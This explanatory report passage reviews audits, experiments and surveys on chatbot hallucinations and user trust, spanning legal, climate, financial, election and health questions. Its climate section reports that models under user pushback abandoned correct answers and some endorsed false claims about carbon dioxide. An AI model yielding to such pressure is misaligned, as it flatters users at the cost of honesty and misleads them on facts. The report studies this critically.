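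These hallucination rates are percentages of all questions. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often by this measure, although Lexis+ AI gave about three times as many accurate answers. If the researchers had divided by the number of answers that were not accurate, as Artificial Analysis does, Lexis+ AI would have looked far worse, with a rate of 49% compared with about 21% for Ask Practical Law AI, even though it was far more useful to a lawyer.

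The definition caused a dispute because many people use "hallucination" only for invented cases. Citing a real case for something the court never decided meets a promise of real, working citations but fails the Stanford test. The broader definition seems better for lawyers, since a real case with the wrong holding is harder to spot than a case that doesn't exist. Because the test uses this definition, the 17% and 33% are not rates of invented cases.

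The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool, because the company had not given the researchers access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected, fairly, that Ask Practical Law AI draws on practical guidance and was the wrong product for general legal research. The company then provided access to the Westlaw tool, which answered about twice as many questions accurately as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated about twice as often.

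Thomson Reuters said its own tests, which reflected how customers use the Westlaw tool, had shown about 90% accuracy. The Stanford questions included false premises and recent changes in the law, which are both likely to cause errors, so the gap between 90% and Stanford's 42% doesn't prove that either side measured badly. Only the Stanford researchers published their questions, so outsiders can examine only their figure.

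### Climate facts under pressure

People often question a model's answer, and a test that asks each question once can't measure how the model responds. UNESCO and University College London tested this in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report covering up to 33 models that they presented at the COP31 climate conference on November 16, 2026. In one experiment, researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with fabricated evidence, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026).

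*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed, so a model that started at 90% would end up at 55% to 59%. Every model changed at least some of its answers under this pressure, and some agreed with the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement. If 40 of 100 right answers eventually changed, for example, about 32 would have changed at once. Leona Verdadero, the report's lead author at UNESCO, told UN News that the models can reverse their answers in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back, which sounds like 80% of all the answers challenged. Heath's numbers fit 80% of the changed answers better, because losing 80% of its right answers would cut a model's accuracy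 from 90% to 18%, a fall of 72 points.

The experiment measures only whether a model resists incorrect challenges. A model that never changed its answers would get a perfect score, but it would also reject valid corrections. To find out whether a model resists only the incorrect challenges, researchers would also have to challenge wrong answers with true information. Sycophantic models would do well on that test even though they would do badly on the one in the report.

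The wider report also found large differences between tasks and languages. The best models answered 88% to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, but only 71% to 77% of questions about whether evidence supported or contradicted a claim. Average accuracy was 33.8%, about what guessing would produce, on whether the combined effect of two climate policies would be greater than, less than or equal to the sum of their separate effects. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and 78.3% in Swahili, so the share of answers that were not correct was nearly twice as high in Swahili.

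### OpenAI's measurements on ChatGPT conversations

Developers can see what people ask their AI systems, whereas outside auditors have to guess. For the GPT-5 system card (2025), a document on the model's safety and performance, OpenAI tested models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations and let them browse the web. A grader model, also with web access, checked the answers for minor and major factual errors.

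| | Claims with any error | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 4.5% | 4.8% |

The two columns differ in which errors they count, as well as in the unit. A minor error, such as a wrong middle initial, might raise the first figure but not the second. This helps explain how the reasoning version could have almost the same percentage in both, even though an answer usually contains many claims.

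OpenAI also had people check claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader 75% of the time, and OpenAI concluded from inspecting the disagreements that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Wei and colleagues found something similar for SAFE, but here the company that built the models also judged the disagreements. OpenAI did not publish the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

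OpenAI's results can be compared with the broadcasters' study because ChatGPT's free version ran GPT-4o by default when the broadcasters tested it. The journalists found significant accuracy issues in roughly a fifth of ChatGPT's answers, and OpenAI's grader found major errors in 20.6% of GPT-4o's. Some of that agreement may be luck, since ChatGPT users ask about much more than news, but it is still evidence that the journalists' standard of accuracy was not unusually harsh. ChatGPT's overall figure in the broadcasters' study, 36%, was higher mainly because it included other faults, such as poor sourcing.

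A representative sample can understate the error rate for people who ask factual questions. Many people use ChatGPT to rewrite an email or plan a meal, and the answers may contain few facts that could be wrong. Including them lowers the share of answers with an error without making the product any safer for someone asking about a drug dose. For questions about one subject, an audit on that subject is therefore more suitable than the system card's figures, which describe typical use.

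### Why the figures differ so widely

The failure rate an audit reports depends heavily on how it defines failure. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) describes a test by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers. Saturn asked each model 121 financial questions, five times each. An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and the 17 current models passed 43% of the time on average.

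A standard that requires every point to be right produces low scores even when most of an answer is right. If an answer needs eight points and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, the answer will pass 43% of the time.

At least 55% of the failures were omissions. Fabricated rules made up 6.1% of failures (about 3.5% of all answers), and outdated guidance made up 2.3% (about 1.3% of all answers). The remaining 36% were other kinds of failure, which may include wrong figures. At most about a quarter of all answers therefore failed for a reason other than being incomplete, so the headline's claim that the answers were "wrong" most of the time is misleading. Leaving out a tax deadline can cost someone as much as getting it wrong, but the 3.5% is the relevant figure for how often chatbots invent financial rules. Saturn also has a commercial interest in showing that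 consumers need advisers.

The choice of questions can change the result just as much. A study of seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026 found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, according to a summary of NPR's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. The Stochastic Parrot's *Chatbots Were Asked Different Voter Questions. The Error Rates Differ Too* (2026), a machine-written comparison of news coverage, reports error rates of 5.1% for all voter questions in the same study and almost 40% for election queries in a different study.

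Auditors have good reason to choose risky questions, which can expose a dangerous weakness quickly. Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false claims already circulating online, and several repeated the misinformation, in some cases even after the charity had published a correction. This kind of test can't estimate how often people encounter the weakness, because it doesn't measure how many users ask about those fakes.

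Some audit questions contain a deliberate error. The British consumer group Which? asked about investing a £25,000 allowance in an ISA, a tax-free savings account, when the real limit is £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot failed to correct the figure, according to TechRound. The test is realistic because people do misremember tax limits, but a model could fail it even if it would give the correct limit when asked directly.

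Two audits can rank the same products differently. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* and the broadcasters' news study both put Perplexity first. But Gemini scored 69% and ChatGPT 64% in the Which? test, whereas the broadcasters found significant issues in twice as many of Gemini's answers as ChatGPT's. Gemini's faults in the broadcasters' study were mostly about sources, so a test that gives sources less weight would rank it higher.

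The product can also change during an audit or between audits. The EBU and BBC cite an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots declined to answer 31% of questions in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted live web search. NewsGuard reported that the chatbots' rate of false information had nearly doubled. Results also differ between versions available at the same time. In Saturn's test, free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%, so an auditor who tests only paid versions will miss much of what the public sees.

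### Where fixed tests do better

Tests with a fixed answer key can be much larger than audits, because nobody has to read each reply. The Open Data Institute, a British research organization, generated more than 22,000 question-and-answer pairs from the UK government's website and used them to test 11 models for factuality, abstention and length. It found that answers varied widely and had "long tails", meaning rare but serious deviations, which a test of 22 questions like Full Fact's would be unlikely to find.

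Facts that change are hard to grade with an answer key, and SimpleQA excludes them. The assistants in the broadcasters' study did worst on stories whose facts were changing, so SimpleQA scores are weak evidence of whether a product will use this week's article instead of last year's.

Fixed tests are better than audits for finding out why a model failed. If a model without web access gives the wrong date for a battle, the error comes from what the model learned or how it used that knowledge. If a chatbot with web search names the wrong pope, it may have found an outdated page, misread a current one, or not searched at all. The EBU and BBC traced some errors to outdated sources and others to current sources that the assistant had misrepresented, but they had to open the links one at a time to do this.

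Researchers can also rerun a fixed test when a new model appears. For example, EcoEval, an open-source test by Lechtenboerger, Pataranutaporn and Maes, checks whether models give accurate climate information and correct users' misconceptions. An audit is harder to repeat because the company may have replaced the product and the news has changed. If the auditors keep every answer along with its date, settings and cited pages, later researchers can at least regrade the old answers by a different standard.

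## Controlled experiments on when users believe AI answers

Researchers use controlled experiments to find out how many people believe a chatbot's wrong answers, which an audit can't show. They know whether each answer is right, vary how it looks or sounds, and measure how people respond. For example, they might randomly assign people to read the same false answer in a friendly or a neutral tone. If the friendly group believes it more, by a margin too large to be chance, the researchers can attribute the difference to tone.

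Some experiments measure belief in an answer and others measure reliance on it, but both should include right and wrong answers. A warning that lowered belief in every answer by ten points would look like a success if researchers tested it only on wrong answers, but it would leave people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to judge how likely a language model's answers were to be correct. *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published the paper, and Steyvers told UC Irvine (2025) that it shows "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know".

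GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of school and professional subjects, and a small version of GPT-4o answered 336 trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers and saw the question, the answer and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated this confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers. For the trivia questions, they asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

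In the first experiment, 122 people read explanations in the models' usual style. For all three models, people's confidence matched the model's accuracy much less closely than the model's own confidence did, a difference called the calibration gap. People's calibration error was about 29 percentage points in the tests with GPT-3.5, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the subject. On the multiple-choice questions, most of the error came from overestimating the models.

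Part of this gap may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues spread them across the models' confidence levels, so many were hard for the models, and the three models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. A participant who expected a model to do as well as it does on ordinary questions would have seemed overconfident.

This objection applies less to the discrimination gap, because the gap depends on how people rank answers, not on how confident they are overall. AUC (area under the curve) measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect discrimination gives 100%.

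| | The model's own confidence | People reading its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 78% | 59% |

The models' probabilities were therefore a fair guide to which answers were doubtful, but very little of that information reached people through the explanations.

### Longer explanations and matched wording

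In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the models' explanations and the confidence expressed in each answer ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure"). For GPT-3.5, the typical long explanation had 115 words and the short one 34. A third version, of about nine words, gave only the answer and the stated confidence.

People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with length, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for this was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the nine-word version, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are low because the researchers varied the wording regardless of whether the answer was right.

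The researchers estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence by reanalyzing only the judgments in which the two happened to match, such as "not sure" on an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In this subset, both gaps were narrower for all three models. This is a simulation, since no participant saw matched wording throughout. People who did might learn to rely on it more, in which case the simulation understates the benefit.

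Matching the wording to the model's confidence helped participants judge the model's answers, but it didn't make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose an answer after reading the model's, and they agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can find a better one. Most of these participants lacked the expertise to do that, though outside an experiment they could have looked up the answer.

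### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

Access to AI can also change whether people answer at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers designed the questions so that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong.

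In Study 1a, the AI group could ask the live model each question. The later studies used wrong answers that the researchers had saved from the model, and in Study 4 participants saw the advice without asking for it. In Studies 2 to 4, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no penalty for declining to answer. The table gives the results without AI and then with it.

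| | Said "I don't know" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, unpaid | 36% → 6% | |
| Study 1b, unpaid | 44% → 3% | |
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

Across the three studies that measured accuracy, unpaid participants' accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2%. Accuracy here is the share of all six questions answered correctly, so some people must have given wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

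Participants with AI were also more confident. In Study 2, average confidence among unpaid participants, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 30 without AI and 76 with it. Fewer "I don't know" replies explain little of this difference. Even if everyone without AI who gave that reply had reported a confidence of 0, the other answers in that group would have averaged only about 36.

Payment led people to consult the AI less often, on an average of 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. When AI was available, payment raised accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points and the share of "I don't know" answers by at most 6 points. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would encourage "I don't know" answers less when AI was available, but they found no significant evidence of this.

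The payment rule works like the net score. Among paid participants in Study 3, those without AI got 27% of the questions right and 32% wrong, a net score of −5. Those with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, a net score of −60.

Participants may have been sensibly delegating to a tool they expected to be reliable, although Marcoccia and colleagues rule this out because the advice was wrong. The participants didn't know it was wrong. Someone whose usual chatbot is right about most films could reasonably expect the same here, especially without feedback. The researchers themselves report that three stronger models, including GPT-5.5, often answered five of the six questions correctly.

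Because the advice was deliberately wrong, the fall in accuracy is also not an estimate of AI's effect in ordinary use. If the advice had been right 80% of the time, the same willingness to follow it would have raised accuracy far above 27%, and answering instead of saying "I don't know" would usually have been an improvement. The experiments show how people behave when an AI is wrong and nothing warns them. The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" would become as rare if the advice were usually correct.

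### Conversational and warm answers

The tone of an answer can make people believe it more. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people who thought they were trying out a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave all of them false information, but its style was more conversational for some than for others. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

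People found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that a conversational style makes people less likely to apply what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether a conversational style would have raised belief in true answers just as much.

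In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer. Three of the answers were right and three were wrong. The answers had a neutral version and a warm version, with the same facts in both. To produce the warm version, a model rewrote the neutral answer with emojis and emotional words, and the researchers added "Amazing question!" at the start and a friendly offer of more help at the end.

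People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm than when it was neutral, even though every question came with a web search button and they could open any other site. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited. Some people always checked the answers and others never did. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing views of chatbots, such as how much they trusted them, and much less on the answer itself.

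Participants rated even the neutral chatbot above the middle of the warmth scale, so a comparison with a colder one might have shown a larger effect. The warmth came from a prompt and some editing, whereas training a model to be warm could change the content of its answers as well as their tone.

### Confidence labels

Developers could also attach a confidence label to each answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a 2026 conference paper, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw advice labeled with high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The advice looked like AI output but came from a script that was right on ten of the puzzles.

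Fregosi and colleagues call a label calibrated if it is high on correct advice or low on wrong advice. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on the seven with misleading labels (high on wrong advice or low on correct advice). The other five puzzles had medium labels.

People followed the high and low labels even though the labels were appropriate eight times and misleading seven times, which made them almost useless as a guide over the whole session. The result therefore shows how much depends on whether a label that people trust happens to be right, not that people can recognize good calibration. Some of the gap may also come from how hard the puzzles were, because different puzzles had different labels and everyone saw them in the same order.

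Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied the calibration of a whole AI system. They asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs, with three options for each. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average stated confidence differed between groups.

| Average stated confidence | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from the advice |
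|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points |

Confidence that was ten points too low or too high in the AI's answers reduced people's accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Only 29% of the group with the underconfident AI and 26% of the group with the overconfident one correctly identified the problem.

In a second experiment, also with 126 people, Li, Yang and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on practice tasks. About three-quarters now recognized the problem. They accepted wrong advice from the overconfident AI less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often, and their final results did not significantly improve. Someone who knows that an AI overstates its confidence by ten points could subtract ten, but these participants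 also lost trust in the AI's answers, although its accuracy had not changed.

### Ratings before and after people learn the truth

All these effects depend on people not knowing whether the answer is right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, measured what happens once they find out. They showed 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about snake plant care, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions gave a wrong answer. The wrong drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

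Some screenshots had no factuality indicator (a feature that helps users judge whether an answer is true). Others had a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed. Participants rated the answer, learned whether it was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

Before learning which answers were right, participants rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 on average and wrong answers 3.63. Among those who saw a confidence indicator, the average was 3.77 when it was high and 3.62 when it was low. The indicator was unrelated to whether the answer was right, but it affected ratings as much as correctness did, and both effects were small. The gap between right and wrong answers was not significantly larger for the physics question, although anyone who remembered that acceleration is force divided by mass could have caught the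 error.

Learning whether the answer was right had a far larger effect. Among people who had seen a confidence indicator, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. The type of indicator no longer made a significant difference, although on average trust fell further after a high-confidence indicator (0.57 points) than after a low one (0.41).

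These results support the claim that hallucinations undermine trust, but almost only for errors that people discover. Before participants learned whether the answer was correct, they trusted right answers only 0.08 standard deviations more than wrong ones. Afterward the difference was 1.94. The experiment may understate how well people judge answers when something depends on their judgment, because participants saw a single screenshot and had no decision to make.

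### Cues people use when they cannot check

In several of these experiments, the researchers changed an answer's length, tone or stated confidence without making it more likely to be right, and people's belief or reliance still changed. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people process explanations shallowly and use simple features, such as length, to predict accuracy.

The same habit often works well with people. A colleague who explains something at length and sounds sure usually knows more than one who hesitates, partly because being confidently wrong damages a reputation. Length and stated confidence are much weaker signs of knowledge in a language model. The researchers changed both by adding a few words to the prompt, while the answer stayed the same.

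Fluency probably matters too, but the evidence is less direct because none of these experiments compared fluent and clumsy answers containing the same facts. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to reply. Their data also fit two other explanations they list: people may trust the AI, or having an answer ready may make the downsides of committing to one seem smaller.

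In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested how people respond when a chatbot answers medical questions with expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure, but...". Warren and colleagues report that these phrases affected both trust and reliance, and that people were highly sensitive to the exact wording. Developers therefore can't assume that one hedge will work as well as another.

Knowing about chatbots seems to help people judge AI answers more than feeling knowledgeable about the subject does. Yazan and colleagues found that people who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated their own expertise highly were not reliably better at judging the model's answers.

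### What warnings and checks cost

Accurate signals of uncertainty can help people tell right answers from wrong ones, as the matched wording and the calibrated labels did. Tools for checking answers can also help, if people use them. Liao and Sundar compared no verification option with a warning icon, an optional button and a button that people had to click before continuing. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not reduce trust in the false information, but that trust fell among people who clicked a button. When the button was optional, nearly half clicked it. Those people may already have been more skeptical, so the optional button may explain only part of the drop in trust.

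The tool people use to check an answer may also matter. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who consulted another AI source were more accurate, but ordinary web searches were not linked to better accuracy. The design may have put web search at a disadvantage. The researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so someone who checked one on the web could easily have found a page that agreed with it.

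A system seems less useful to users when it admits uncertainty. Participants in the study by Fregosi and colleagues rated the usefulness of each piece of advice from 1 to 4. The average was 2.48 with a high-confidence label, 2.24 with a medium one and 1.87 with a low one. Calibration made little difference by comparison, with averages of 2.21 for calibrated labels and 2.09 for misleading ones. These ratings give some support to the worry that users prefer definite answers, but they don't show that users would switch to another product.

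Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also made people more likely to reject correct answers. Whether such a warning is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose people would otherwise accept every answer, and a warning makes them reject half of the wrong answers and a tenth of the right ones. They would then reject more wrong answers than right ones only if more than one in six of the system's answers were wrong.

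| System's accuracy | Wrong answers avoided per 100 | Right answers lost per 100 | Error penalty above which the warning helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 95% | 2.5 | 9.5 | 3.8 |

The warning is worthwhile with a system that is right half the time even if a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, but with a system that is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer has to do nearly four times as much harm as a right one does good. The AI was wrong on 50% of the questions in the experiments by Fregosi and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues, and on 37% to 50% in those by Steyvers and colleagues. OpenAI's grader found major errors in only 4.8% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5. A warning that helps in the laboratory could therefore do more harm than good with a more accurate model, unless errors are very harmful.

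## Surveys and interviews about trust

Surveys reach many more people than experiments do and cover the AI products they already use, but researchers don't check whether the AI answers that respondents have in mind were correct. Respondents typically rate how much they trust chatbots, or how accurate they find them, on a scale of a few points. Someone may choose the highest rating because the chatbot's answers were correct or because they didn't notice its errors.

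### How far people say they trust AI

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American organization, regularly surveys a panel that represents US adults. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026) reports Pew's survey on health information. Plainspoke's newsletter *Tuesday, December 8, 2026* (2026) gives Pew's latest figures on trust in the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) presents an international study by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The Reuters Institute, which studies journalism, asked about chatbots in its Digital News Report 2026, according to the University of Oxford and Press Gazette.

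| Survey | People surveyed | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, October 2025 | 5,111 US adults | Health information from chatbots | 18% of its users find it extremely or very accurate, 58% somewhat accurate |
| Pew, August 2026 | 5,166 US adults | AI summaries in search results | 58% of those who have seen them trust the information at least some |
| Melbourne and KPMG, November 2024 to January 2025 | Over 48,000 people in 47 countries | AI systems in general | 54% are unwilling to trust them or unsure |
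| Reuters Institute, 2026 | Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets | Answers from chatbots | 20% trust them |

The surveys asked about different subjects and defined trust differently, so their results don't contradict each other. The health figure could be reported as 18% or 76%, depending on whether "somewhat accurate" counts as trust. The Melbourne figure covers much more than factual accuracy. Gillespie and colleagues found that people were more skeptical of AI's safety, security and effect on society than of its technical ability, so someone who worries about privacy might still distrust a model that had stopped hallucinating. Summaries can also be less precise than the survey results. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI", although the 54% includes those who were unsure.

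Survey results also depend on who answers. The Decoder reports that, in the same Reuters Institute study, 44% of active users trust AI-generated news, more than double the 20% of all respondents who trust chatbots' answers. Many respondents who aren't active users have little experience of getting news this way, so their answers reflect expectations more than experience.

Comparisons within one survey are more informative because the wording stays the same. Pew asked people to rate the accuracy of each source of health information they used. The share who chose "extremely" or "very" accurate was 65% for health care providers, 48% for major health websites, 18% for chatbots and 7% for social media. This is good evidence that people expect less accuracy from chatbots than from health websites, but it doesn't show that chatbots are less accurate.

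Chatbots can get much better ratings when a survey asks whether their information is helpful instead of accurate. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked people who use chatbots for health reasons "how helpful is the health and medical information you get" from them. Of these 1,306 people, 46% replied "extremely" or "very" helpful, and only 5% chose "not too" or "not at all". Opinions may have improved in the eight months between the two surveys, but people also call information helpful more readily than they call it accurate. Someone may find a wrong explanation of a symptom helpful because it is clear and reassuring.

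### Using what one distrusts

Many people use AI although they are wary of it. In the Melbourne study, 66% of people intentionally used AI regularly and 54% were wary of trusting it. These shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of people were in both groups. Regular use was still more common where trust was higher. In emerging economies, 57% trusted AI and 80% used it regularly, compared with 39% and 58% in advanced economies.

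A quarter of American adults use chatbots to diagnose symptoms, according to Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (2026). In the earlier survey, few users rated the health information highly accurate, but 48% called its convenience extremely or very good. In the June survey, 55% of chatbot users turned to chatbots to get health information quickly, and 43% to get it at little or no cost. Using a doubtful source can be reasonable if the alternative is no information, or if the user only wants a list of questions for a doctor. It is riskier for the 29% of chatbot users who use one to help decide whether to see a doctor.

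Distrust keeps some people from using chatbots. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults, 51% said they never use them (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Of these non-users, 45% called "I don't trust them to give accurate information" a major reason and another 30% called it a minor reason. But 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason and 54% gave privacy, so greater accuracy might not persuade many of them to use chatbots.

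People who use chatbots more also rate them as more accurate. Among those who often get health information from chatbots, 45% call it highly accurate, compared with 13% of less frequent users. Good experiences may have raised their trust, or people who trusted chatbots from the start may use them more. A single survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and either could be true even if chatbots didn't give frequent users more accurate answers.

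Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025. Of the people who ever use chatbots for news, 57% notice apparent errors at least sometimes. This share of people can't be converted into an error rate for answers. In the broadcasters' 2025 audit, journalists found significant accuracy issues in 20% of answers. If errors occurred at random at that rate, a person who read ten answers would have an 89% chance of getting at least one such error, so some of the other 43% have probably missed errors, even if chatbots have improved since the audit. Plainspoke notes that only 29% of these news users find it easy to tell what is true.

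At work, two in three employees in the Melbourne study reported relying on AI output without evaluating it, and over half said AI had led them to make mistakes. The study surveyed more than 32,000 employees, according to the University of Melbourne's *Media and Events* page. The two-in-three figure is a share of employees, including people who skip the check only when little depends on it, so it doesn't show how much AI output goes unchecked.

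### What people say after meeting hallucinations

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) examines how hallucinations affect trust in everyday use. It reports an online survey of 192 people, nearly all from German-speaking countries, which ran from December 2024 to January 2025. The questions were mostly open-ended and used ChatGPT as the example. Five respondents had never used a language model. Of the other 187, 49% said their trust was unchanged, 20% reported a minor fall and 31% a significant one.

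An answer of "unchanged" could come from someone who still trusts ChatGPT or from someone who never did. One participant wrote of having been "very skeptical from the beginning". The 49% is also a share of all participants, not just those who had noticed a hallucination. Only 68% were sure they had come across one, while 18% said they hadn't and 14% didn't know. If everyone in those last two groups reported unchanged trust, the remaining 17 percentage points would represent only a quarter of the people who had noticed a hallucination.

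The survey itself also lowered trust. It showed participants an example of a hallucination, and some apparently hadn't known that such errors occur. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." Ryser and colleagues acknowledge that their figures partly reflect this effect. Trust also fell sharply in the experiment by Warren and colleagues once people learned that an answer was wrong.

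Trust also depended on the stakes. One participant said they trusted ChatGPT's information 100% when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct. The stakes do not change how likely an answer is to be true, so the participant may have been describing a stricter threshold for acting on it, which is sensible when errors would do more harm. About 11% of participants described adjusting their trust in this way, and 25% said that whether they checked an answer depended on the possible consequences. Others may do the same but not have mentioned it.

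Of the participants, 38% said they always verify ChatGPT's output, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The 62% who don't always check is close to the two in three employees in the Melbourne study, but the same replies could also be reported as 89% of users checking. These figures may overstate how much participants check, since some who said they check everything also admitted to accepting ChatGPT's summaries uncritically.

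Ryser and colleagues show that hallucinations lead people to adjust their trust. They conclude that people calibrate it, but trust is calibrated only if it matches how reliable the system is, and the researchers didn't measure how often ChatGPT had been right for these participants.

### The System Hallucination Scale

People fill in the questionnaire in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* right after using a chatbot, so it is clearer which of the chatbot's answers they have in mind than when a survey asks about trust in general. They rate ten statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with one favorable and one unfavorable statement for each of five qualities.

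| Quality | Favorable statement (shortened) | Unfavorable statement (shortened) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | The response was reliable | The model often gave false information | 0.34 |
| Sources | Sources were easy to find and verify | The model often omitted or invented sources | 0.18 |
| Logic | The reasoning was structured and supported | The reasoning had unfounded steps | 0.31 |
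| Deceptiveness | False information was easy to recognize | The model stated falsehoods confidently | 0.09 |
| Response to guidance | I could get more accurate answers by prompting | The model ignored me and repeated falsehoods | 0.29 |

If *p* is the rating of the favorable statement and *n* that of the unfavorable one, the score for that quality is

*s* = (*p* − *n*)/4

Someone who agrees that the response was reliable (+1) and disagrees that the model often gave false information (−1) gives the model a score of 0.5 for factual accuracy. The overall score is the average of the five scores and runs from −1 to +1, with higher scores meaning the chatbot seemed more reliable. Adding 1 and multiplying by 50 converts it to a scale from 0 to 100.

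The validation study had 193 participants, none of whom developed AI professionally. Each used two of five chatbots in October and November 2025, which produced 386 completed questionnaires. In each session they asked at least three questions on subjects they knew or could easily check, and at least three trick questions, such as one about the career of a chemist who never existed. The average overall score was 0.24, or 62 out of 100. This score is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the trick questions were meant to provoke hallucinations.

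The questionnaire took about four minutes, and most of the people who administered it thought participants understood the statements. Its Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how closely ratings of different statements correlate, was 0.87, where 0.80 counts as good. According to the paper, the trick questions probably raised the alpha by making the ratings vary more.

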